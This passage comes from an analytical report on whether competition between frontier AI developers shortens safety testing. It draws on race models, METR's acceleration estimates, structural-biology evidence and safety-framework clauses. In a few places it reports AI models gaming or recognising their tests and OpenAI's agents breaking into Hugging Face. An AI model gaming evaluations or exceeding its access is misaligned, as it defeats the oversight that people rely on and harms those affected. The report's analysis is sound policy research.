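This is evidence against the idea that competition keeps reducing the effort on safety. But the growth rate doesn't measure safety's share of research. If safety and alignment started at 15% of the research effort and everything else grew by 40%, their share would have risen only to about 18%. OpenAI's category probably also includes research on how to train the next model to behave better, which the strict count treats as building models rather than studying existing ones.

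Rough total headcounts are public. In Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a table by Andrew Trask lists 5,567 employees for Anthropic, 10,473 for OpenAI and 10,219 for Google's AI staff, all from LinkedIn in late July 2026. LinkedIn counts depend on people keeping their profiles up to date, and these totals include sales staff and lawyers. If the illustrative ledger's range of 15% to 30% applied to Anthropic, that would be about 840 to 1,670 people, but there is no reason to think it does. Mowshowitz believes the developers are "massively underinvesting" in alignment and safety, and he may be right, but we can't tell from these headcounts.

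The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compares developers more directly. In its December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies in six areas, and the best overall grade was a C+. The experts assessed policies, published research and the companies' own answers. The grades are useful for comparing practices, but they can't be used to work out how many researchers each company has.

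### When AI agents do part of the research

Headcount measures effort well only if people do the work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that, as of August, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude carries the work forward while people supervise it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure does not mean that Claude replaced 26% of the staff or produced 26% of the useful results.

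When AI agents help with the work, the share of staff who study models can differ from the share of output that comes from studying them. Suppose agents triple the output of the 85 people outside the strict count and raise that of the 15 study staff by half. The headcount still shows 15%, but study now accounts for only about 8% of the output. If the gains were reversed, its share would rise to about 26%. Correcting a headcount for this requires knowing which kind of work agents speed up more.

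There is little evidence on how much of the work of studying existing models AI agents can do. OpenAI estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. None of these three kinds of work is the study of existing models, but OpenAI's automated red teaming shows that agents can do some of that work too.

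Teams of equal size can also have very different amounts of AI help. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. A developer could keep ten people on interpretability and still shift effort from studying models to building them by giving its training teams more agent time.

The estimates of how much agents help a researcher disagree widely.

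- OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents are worth ten without, each person's output rises by about two-thirds.
- Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so he used several economic models to translate the figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.
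- In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools. The median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.
- Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* relays from METR's report.

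The last figure is the least reliable. It comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. METR called such answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already recommended that Anthropic change the framing of its staff surveys, question more people and offer finer answer options.

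### What METR measured at Anthropic

A better approach is to measure how fast the models improve. METR worked on this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on test scores, training methods, computing power and headcount.

The main measure was the score of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR attributes the difference to its data on newer, unreleased models,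 according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR's overall judgement is more cautious than the confidence interval. It believes that Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. The index consists of tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate progress on messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster.

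Whether AI caused the acceleration is a separate question. The Straits Times combined the acceleration and its cause when it summarised the finding as models "improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI". METR is confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't account for why it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. On a simple reading, AI help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Staff told METR that AI systems mainly assisted human researchers and did little of the work entirely on their own.

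METR did not measure whether the study of existing models also sped up, which matters for interpreting the counts. If the 15 study staff in the ledger work 52 weeks a year, they provide 780 weeks of work for each year of progress at the old pace. At 1.9 times that pace, the same progress takes a little over six months, and the same staff provide only about 410 weeks of work. They would have to become 1.9 times as productive to do as much study for the same amount of progress. A developer can therefore keep its share of study staff constant, or even raise it a little, and still fall behind in understanding its models.

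### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still say that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% estimate, and they can't recalculate the 1.9 because the scores of unreleased models are private. No outsider can check Anthropic's 26% or OpenAI's figures for workweeks and agent success rates.

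METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows why independent checks matter. The report stated that Anthropic's models had not reached the point where AI makes two years of progress possible in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public version of the report understated the acceleration.

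Anthropic has a serious argument for secrecy. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and show other developers how to go faster.

That argument is much weaker when applied to how developers divide their effort between studying models and building them. A rival would learn little about how to train a better model from knowing that Anthropic spent 15% of its research hours, or 4% of its chip time, examining finished ones. Developers could publish both figures every quarter, with agent time listed separately, and let an outside assessor compare them with internal records. Any rule that reserved a fixed share of the budget for study would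 require such figures anyway.

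## Modelling how rivalry shortens study

A formal model can show how rivalry would shorten testing windows, in enough detail for somebody to check the claim against data, but it cannot establish whether rivalry or something else is shortening them.

### A race with one winner

The best-known model of this kind comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

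Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The teams don't care who wins when e = 0, and a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it runs an extra risk of ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

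The other two cases follow similar reasoning. In the table, x is a team's own capability and Δ is the leader's margin over the second team. No safety level can exceed 1.

| What each team knows | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en, otherwise 0 |
| Its own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1, otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
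| Every team's capability | Δ/e for the leader | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e, otherwise 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

Setting µ = 2 gives these chances of disaster.

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As expected, more teams and more enmity usually make the race more dangerous. A higher µ makes it safer, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own capabilities or their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. Teams that know neither have to choose one safety level for all these situations, and they choose a fairly high one.

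Two exceptions are less well known. First, if teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams makes the race safer. At e = 0.5 and µ = 6, for example, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. Second, if µ and e are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

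This race ends once one developer wins. But frontier developers overtake each other every few weeks, and a developer whose AI model fails usually loses money and reputation without the competition ending. A model of study time therefore has to represent a contest over one release among many.

### An illustration with two developers

The following example is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Two developers have each finished a model. Developer i studies its model for tᵢ weeks before releasing it, its rival studies for tⱼ weeks, and developer i receives

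V/(1 + exp(k(tᵢ − tⱼ))) − L·p₀·exp(−tᵢ/τ) − c·tᵢ

The first term is revenue. The two developers compete for sales worth V and split them equally if they release at the same time. Otherwise, the later one loses customers, and k sets how readily customers switch. At k = 0.2, a developer that releases four weeks earlier gets 69% of the sales.

The second term is the expected loss from a failure, such as a dangerous fault that the developer missed. An unstudied model fails with probability p₀, and the developer loses L if a model fails. Study reduces the probability of failure quickly at first and then more slowly. After τ weeks, the probability is 37% of p₀.

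The last term is the direct cost of study, c for each week of staff and chips.

Let V = 100, k = 0.2, L = 400, p₀ = 0.2, τ = 4 and c = 1. If both developers study for the same time t, further study costs each developer V·k/4 = 5 per week in lost revenue and 1 per week in direct costs. It reduces the expected loss by (L·p₀/τ)·exp(−t/τ) = 20·exp(−t/4) per week. Neither developer wants to change its choice when 20·exp(−t/4) = 6, so t = 4·ln(20/6), or about 4.8 weeks, and the failure risk is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% per model.

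If customers switch twice as readily (k = 0.4), the cost of a week rises to 10 + 1 = 11. Study time falls to 4·ln(20/11), or about 2.4 weeks, and the risk rises to 11%. Each developer still gets half the sales, but its payoff drops from about 21 to less than 4.

If the two developers chose a single study time together, neither would lose customers by waiting, and the loss from each week of delay would be only 1. The best joint choice is t = 4·ln 20, or about 12 weeks, with a risk of 1% and a payoff of 34 each.

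Neither developer would keep to 12 weeks on its own. If its rival studies for 12 weeks, a developer does best by studying for about 6. A seventh week would cost it about 3.5 in lost sales and 1 in direct costs, and would save about 4.5 in expected losses. The developer that releases after 6 weeks takes 77% of the sales and gets 53, while its rival gets 7. The rival then has a strong reason to cut its own study, and both end up back at 4.8 weeks.

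Solving for the remaining risk instead of the time gives τ(V·k/4 + c)/L, which does not depend on the initial risk p₀. Developers study a more dangerous model for longer, but only until its remaining risk is the same as that of a safer one. That level of risk depends on how much developers lose in the market by delaying, compared with how much they lose from a failure.

### When cooperation becomes rational

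Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave a general condition for cooperation between companies in this position. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Let a be a company's payoff if both cooperate, b if only it cooperates, c if only its rival does, and d if neither does. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is rational when

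p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Cooperation therefore becomes more likely when a developer has more trust that its rival will cooperate (a higher p), more to gain from mutual cooperation (a higher a), less to lose from being the only one to cooperate (a higher b), less to gain from exploiting a cooperative rival (a lower c), and more to lose if neither cooperates (a lower d).

In the two-developer example, let cooperating mean 12 weeks of study and defecting mean 4.8. One developer's payoffs are then as follows.

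| | Rival studies 12 weeks | Rival studies 4.8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Studies 12 weeks | 34 | 3 |
| Studies 4.8 weeks | 52 | 21 |

The shorter study's payoff is 18 higher in both columns, so a developer would cut its study short even if it fully trusted its rival not to. Only a change in the payoffs would prevent this, such as a penalty of more than 18 for stopping at 4.8 weeks.

Askell and colleagues point out that cooperation is easier when companies interact repeatedly, because each can reward or punish what the other did last time. Suppose each developer studies for 12 weeks until the other breaks the pattern, and then returns to 4.8 weeks for good. A developer that breaks the pattern gains 19 once and loses 13 on every later model. Keeping to 12 weeks is then the better choice if a developer values its next model at least 60% as much as the present one. If a breach goes unnoticed for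 one more model, the threshold rises to 77%.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied a similar problem in a continuous race between two firms. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of top speed. If the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's.

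The outcome depends on how hazardous racing is. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival never did. Between these thresholds, racing and pacing are both equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

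In the middle range, the outcome can depend on what each firm expects the other to do, so trust matters in a way it does not in the two-developer example. This is partly because a disaster ruins both firms, whereas in the example each developer is harmed only by its own failures, and partly because the firms can respond to each other. The example better fits a developer that mainly fears lawsuits over its own product, while Fudenberg and Koh's model better fits one that fears a catastrophe for everyone.

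Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. In most of the middle range, it then survives only if the delay is short enough. Information about rivals has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose once and can't respond to each other, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, and each is less tempted to cheat if the other will soon find out. Since developers release models repeatedly, Fudenberg and Koh's result probably fits them better. If so, unreleased models that are well ahead of the public ones would be an obstacle to cooperation.

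### Unequal leads and more rivals

The example assumes that the developers finish their models at the same time. If one finishes four weeks before the other, each loses fewer customers by studying for an extra week, because fewer customers are undecided between them. Both then study for about 5.3 weeks instead of 4.8, and the risk falls to 5.3%.

A lead plausibly makes the leader more careful, which agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it is doubtful that the follower becomes equally careful. In their model, when teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it has caught up.

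Experiments with people also contradict the example on this point. *Humans Are More Diverse* describes one such game, by Domingos and Han, in which two companies choose each round between a safe step that advances them by 1 and an unsafe step that advances them by 1.5. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and a company that has taken unsafe steps may lose everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and that participants also reacted to their opponent's last move. The result suggests that the developer in second place cuts its study first, although the participants were playing a simple game, not running companies.

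Later models also add more rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, each races even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for it.

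*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same curve for winning customers as the two-developer example, but lets developers choose how much of their computing power goes to capability research. In the main scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts. They would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. A racing developer accepts a month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points under the common rule. Competition for customers accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points, and another 0.5 arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger it causes.

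Gan presents these figures as an illustration. They are based on an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from another group's scenario. If the chance is 25% instead, competition for customers explains less than half of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes.

In his model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the developers kept their pace, but they speed up in response, so it falls only to 66%. If just one of the three developers slows to the pace that a common rule would set for all of them, the other two also slow somewhat, but the risk falls by only 27% as much as it would under that rule.

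Gan's third result, which is harder to accept, is that if every developer published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the common-rule pace. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argued that publication would instead help others go faster. Gan leaves that effect out by assuming that developers who share their findings advance no faster than each would alone. Gan also notes that in practice developers publish late and incompletely, and that their research reaches foreign rivals.

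### Harm to outsiders and safety that sells

In the two-developer example, L covers only what a failure costs the developer. Suppose each failure also costs outsiders 1,600, four times as much. The best study time for everyone is then 4·ln 100, or about 18 weeks, but the developers' own choices do not change. Two developers that cooperated perfectly would still ignore the harm to outsiders and release after 12 weeks, about six weeks too early. Rivalry shortens study further, to 4.8 weeks. If the developers had to pay for all the harm, they would study for about 11 weeks even as rivals.

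*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, makes a similar distinction. In its model, products become both better and safer the longer a firm works on them. Even a monopolist releases earlier than is best for society because it ignores the harm to others, and competition from a rival makes the release earlier still. A firm is willing to release first once its product's discounted value reaches (1 − α)/α of its peak, where α is now the first mover's share of the market. That threshold is two-thirds of the peak at a 60% share and a quarter at 80%. So rivals may release too early even when waiting would improve the product.

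The result can change more when study makes the model more attractive to customers, for instance by reducing its errors. If each week of study wins back half the customers lost to that week of delay, study in the example rises from 4.8 to 7 weeks. If each week won back more customers than the delay lost, competition would push study beyond the 12 weeks that are best for the two developers together.

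*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reports a similar result for companies that build products on another company's language model. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The company that supplies the model may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. Frontier developers are in the supplier's position when they sell access to their models. But Tsoy's supplier has no rival, so a shortfall in a developer's safety work doesn't prove that it is racing its competitors.

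### Predictions and untested assumptions

If rivalry shortens study in the way the example describes, testing periods would lengthen as the gap between a developer and its nearest rival grows. Testing periods that stayed equally short regardless of the gap would count against the explanation. Study would also be shorter for products whose customers can switch within a day than for products sold on long contracts.

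More dangerous models should get more study time. In the example, doubling the initial risk adds 2.8 weeks. METR had four weeks with GPT-5 and two with the next model, which was a smaller step. This fits the prediction, although two cases are weak evidence. If the riskiest models get no more time than the others, either developers cannot tell which models are risky or something other than this trade-off sets the schedule.

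Competition is also likely to reduce study of the harm models do to outsiders, but not study of the faults customers notice. A decline in both would suggest a different cause, such as a shortage of staff.

Shorter windows alone would not confirm the model, because better tools could also shorten them. If better tools halved τ, rivals would study for 3.8 weeks instead of 4.8, and the risk would fall from 6% to 3%. Qi also predicts that release dates will cluster, as those of November's three flagships did, but they might cluster because developers receive new chips at about the same time.

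The most important unknown is how readily customers switch. Gan chose a value of about 0.017 a week so that three racing developers would put half their computing power into research. With that value instead of 0.2, the developers in the example would study for 10.5 weeks, and rivalry would shorten the study of each model by only a week and a half. Gan's developers compete for long-term leadership rather than sales of one model, so the two values need not agree. But neither comes from data on customers, and the estimated effect of rivalry ranges from large to very small depending on which is used.

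Models with a single winner assume that coming first brings a large and lasting advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, because latecomers can learn from the leader's work, and that the race may have no end. Critics of the race metaphor writing in Lawfare argue that AI knowledge leaks quickly to competitors, and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep customers with the first company. If they are right, a developer loses less by waiting than most of these models imply.

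The example also treats each week of study as a week of delay. But study can continue during internal use and after release, so rivalry might shorten the testing window without reducing total study. And the example assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption, but they call it a worst case and don't believe it is true.

Finally, little evidence supports the curve that relates study to risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the same shape and also takes the speed of learning as given, though it suggests letting that speed depend on investment in safety research. On this curve, the first week of study is the most useful. Yet GPT-4's testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. If important faults often take that long to find, a 4.8-week window would reduce the risk far less than it does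 in the example, and a developer that could not wait two months would have little reason to study the model at all.

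## Testing whether competition is the cause

Rivalry could explain short testing windows, but so could other causes. Even without rivals, a developer might stop testing after two weeks because more tests would cost too much or reveal too little.

### Other reasons for short study

Some tests are very expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Fifty would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, which could ruin a small testing company but is at most 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue for one quarter. So the price of flaws explains little about how long developers test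 their own models. Chips are a more serious expense, but what a developer gives up by using them for tests depends partly on how much it needs them to keep up with a rival.

Other tests have become too easy. If every model scores 95%, a developer finishes testing quickly and learns little. Amin Karbasi, a chief scientist at Cisco, suspects such scores may mean companies train their models on the tests. Cisco wrote its own benchmark for its new security models because it had no better way to measure them.

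Models also increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise them, according to Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher. Testers must then guess how a model that recognises a test would behave outside it. That difficulty would normally be a reason to study a model for longer, so it explains uncertain results better than it explains short testing periods.

A shortage of specialists could also shorten the time spent studying a model. Few people can judge whether a model's advice would really help someone build a biological weapon, and no developer can train more of them in a few weeks.

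Chan himself blames the terms on which outsiders get access. Companies give testers access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side", and he considers short windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks "downstream of this problem". But the terms of outside access can't explain a short window for the developer's own staff.

Finally, testing may have become faster. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it built automated tests to keep up with this "faster cadence". Many new models are also small improvements on earlier ones. If a model stayed below the "high" capability threshold in OpenAI's framework, models derived from it ordinarily require no additional safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability.

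These explanations predict different things.

| Main cause | What one would expect to see | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between developers | Windows shrink as a rival gets closer | A larger lead, or a rule that binds rivals too |
| Costly tests | Rich developers test for much longer than poor ones | Money |
| Saturated benchmarks | Testers finish early and don't ask for more time | Harder tests |
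| Models that recognise or game tests | Results become less certain even when windows stay the same | Tests that models can't recognise, or ways to look inside them |
| Scarce specialists | Windows are shortest when several models are due at once | More trained testers |
| Voluntary access | Outsiders get much less time than the developer's staff | A legal right of access |
| Faster automated testing | Windows shrink, but no more faults appear after release | Nothing, because study has not suffered |

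Some of the evidence on testing windows already counts against particular rows. Testers who complain of having days instead of weeks have not run out of useful things to do, so saturated benchmarks can't be the only explanation. Outside red teamers had far longer with GPT-4o before its launch than OpenAI's own preparedness team did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if voluntary access were the cause. However, METR's highly uncertain result for GPT-5.6 Sol is what we would expect from a model that games its tests.

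Pressure from governments is harder to separate from rivalry between companies. Business Standard points out that Washington considers leadership in AI strategically important because of China. That pressure would remain even if there were only one American developer.

### Evidence from structural biology

The best evidence that competition makes researchers rush comes from another field. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The database shows how long each team took to deposit a structure after collecting its data. It also includes objective measures of quality, such as how well the structure fits the experimental data, so careless work can be detected even when the protein is important.

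Hill and Stein could not observe how much each team feared being beaten, so they estimated each protein's potential, meaning how heavily other scientists were likely to cite its structure. They based the estimate on facts available in advance, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers on the protein. Their main sample contained 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind.

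Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 3.8 percentage points more likely than those at the 10th to be the object of a race between teams, from a base of about 6%. Teams completed them about two and a half months faster, a reduction of 11%, and the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

The gap in quality might exist because important proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the gap by only a tenth. Hill and Stein also ran a better check, using structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded teams whose task is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, compared with more than four-fifths for other scientists, so they have less reason to worry about coming second. If difficulty caused the whole gap, the gap should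 be just as large in their work.

The gap was much smaller in the structural-genomics groups. After subtracting it, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations and saves more than four months, or 20% of the usual time. They consider the quality estimate conservative because these groups may also compete a little.

Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine having early results for a project. They told a random group that another team was very probably working on the same thing, and told the rest that probably nobody was. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those without one. Yet the group with a rival scored only 3.4% lower on an index of planned quality checks, and 5% to 10% lower on the most substantial ones, such as repeating the key experiment. If AI developers react similarly, competition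 could cut testing time by a third but remove only a few of the tests. However, the biologists were reporting their intentions, and they may not have wanted to admit that they would skip checks.

A larger survey of 8,237 researchers in several fields found that competition shortened the expected time in every field. Fewer than one in ten of the researchers contacted replied.

The structural-genomics groups also show why elapsed time can be a misleading measure of haste. They had less reason to race, yet they took 0.6 years on average from data to deposit, compared with 1.7 years for everybody else, probably in part because they so rarely write a paper. Their structures were slightly better on average, though also simpler.

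Hill and Stein expect similar results only in fields where coming second has a real penalty and where quality comes from steady effort rather than lucky breakthroughs. Whether AI meets either condition is unclear. How much a developer loses by finishing a few weeks behind a rival is unknown, and GPT-4's testers found some dangers only late, which looks more like a sudden breakthrough than the result of steady effort.

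Biologists and AI developers also have different incentives. A biologist who rushes publishes a worse protein structure, and other biologists can see that. A developer that rushes its tests can still sell a model that works well for most customers, so it may be more tempted to rush. But a developer can face lawsuits and new laws if its model does serious harm, while a biologist risks little by publishing a blurry structure.

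Repair is also too slow for AI developers to rely on. Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, but the first improvement to a structure took 3.1 years on average. An AI developer releasing a model every 56 days would put out about 20 more in that time. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost the field between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

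The study makes it considerably more plausible that rivalry shortens the study of AI models, but its numbers should not be carried over.

### Rivals in the safety frameworks

Two frontier developers have safety rules that take their rivals' actions into account. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

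OpenAI can adjust its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that the rival has done this and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

Under a less conspicuous passage that may matter more often, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release could therefore make OpenAI's model easier to approve without anyone invoking the clause on adjustment.

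In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it after the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain an unconditional pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 (February 2026) and no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

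These passages are strong evidence that both companies expect rivals to influence their safety decisions, because neither had anything to gain from looking less strict than it was. They are weaker evidence that rivals affect how long the companies study existing models, because they concern safeguards and pauses, and OpenAI could shorten its tests without lowering any safeguard. The clauses also describe possible actions that the companies may never take.

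### What former staff can tell

Jan Leike complained that computing power was scarce at OpenAI, and Jon Benton complained of underinvestment in safety. According to Business Standard, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control".

Of the three, only Coxon speaks directly of a race, and he is talking about danger rather than the length of tests. Leike's complaint is good evidence that OpenAI preferred to use its chips for something else, but it does not show whether OpenAI wanted the chips to beat a rival, to serve existing customers, or to run experiments it would have run anyway.

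Former staff can reveal things outsiders can't find out, such as which requests managers refused, which dates they moved and what reasons they gave. But even an honest insider can't know how long the company would have studied a model if its rivals had been a year behind. Managers may also blame a rival for a deadline they would have set anyway. People who resign in protest are probably more worried than their colleagues, most of whom stay and say nothing in public.

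Testimony would be much more useful if it described particular decisions, such as a test that managers cancelled the day after a rival announced a model. The accounts of GPT-4o's rushed tests come closest to this, but they do not say that a rival's plans determined the launch date.

### Whether competition can lengthen study

Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. In this race, a developer shows that a responsible practice is possible, and its rivals adopt the practice because recruits, and sometimes customers and the press, begin to ask for it. Rivals can also use the safety techniques the developer publishes. Amodei doesn't use the term to mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

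OpenAI's promise of embedded evaluators, which followed Anthropic's, is at least one good example of Amodei's mechanism, although Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has not fully kept it. The example also suggests a limit, because rivals have most reason to copy what outsiders can see. A recruit can find out whether a company has embedded evaluators, but not whether it studied its last model for two weeks or six. If developers published how long they studied each model, the mechanism might begin to affect study time too.

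Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy also makes its rivals race harder, and adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei partly agrees, saying the approach works from behind, but less powerfully. They therefore disagree about how much extra influence first place brings and whether it is worth the extra speed. Neither offers a number, and the argument can't be settled without one. Mowshowitz also suspects that some recruits praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate its importance, though he thinks the effects are usually good.

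Banks and other customers who want reliable models could also push developers to study their models more. If that pressure were strong, we would expect plenty of research on faults in finance and health care. Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in those areas, but companies may be doing more of this work privately or may have begun it since early 2025.

OpenAI's workweeks on safety and alignment rose 77% during 2026, so competition has not stopped such work from growing, but it might have grown faster without competition. The work per model can also fall while the total grows. If a developer doubles the number of models it releases while its safety work grows by 77%, the work per model falls by about 11%.

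The delays developers have accepted are the best evidence that competition alone does not set their release schedules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its standards. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company that cared only about staying ahead would be unlikely to accept either the delays or the overhead.

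But OpenAI introduced these requirements after its agents broke into Hugging Face, when a second failure would have been especially damaging. A developer that weighs lost sales against the harm from a failure would also slow down in that situation. And OpenAI described its delays on 18 November, one day after it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The delays show that safety concerns can outweigh rivalry for a time, but not whether OpenAI would have waited longer without competition from Anthropic and Google.

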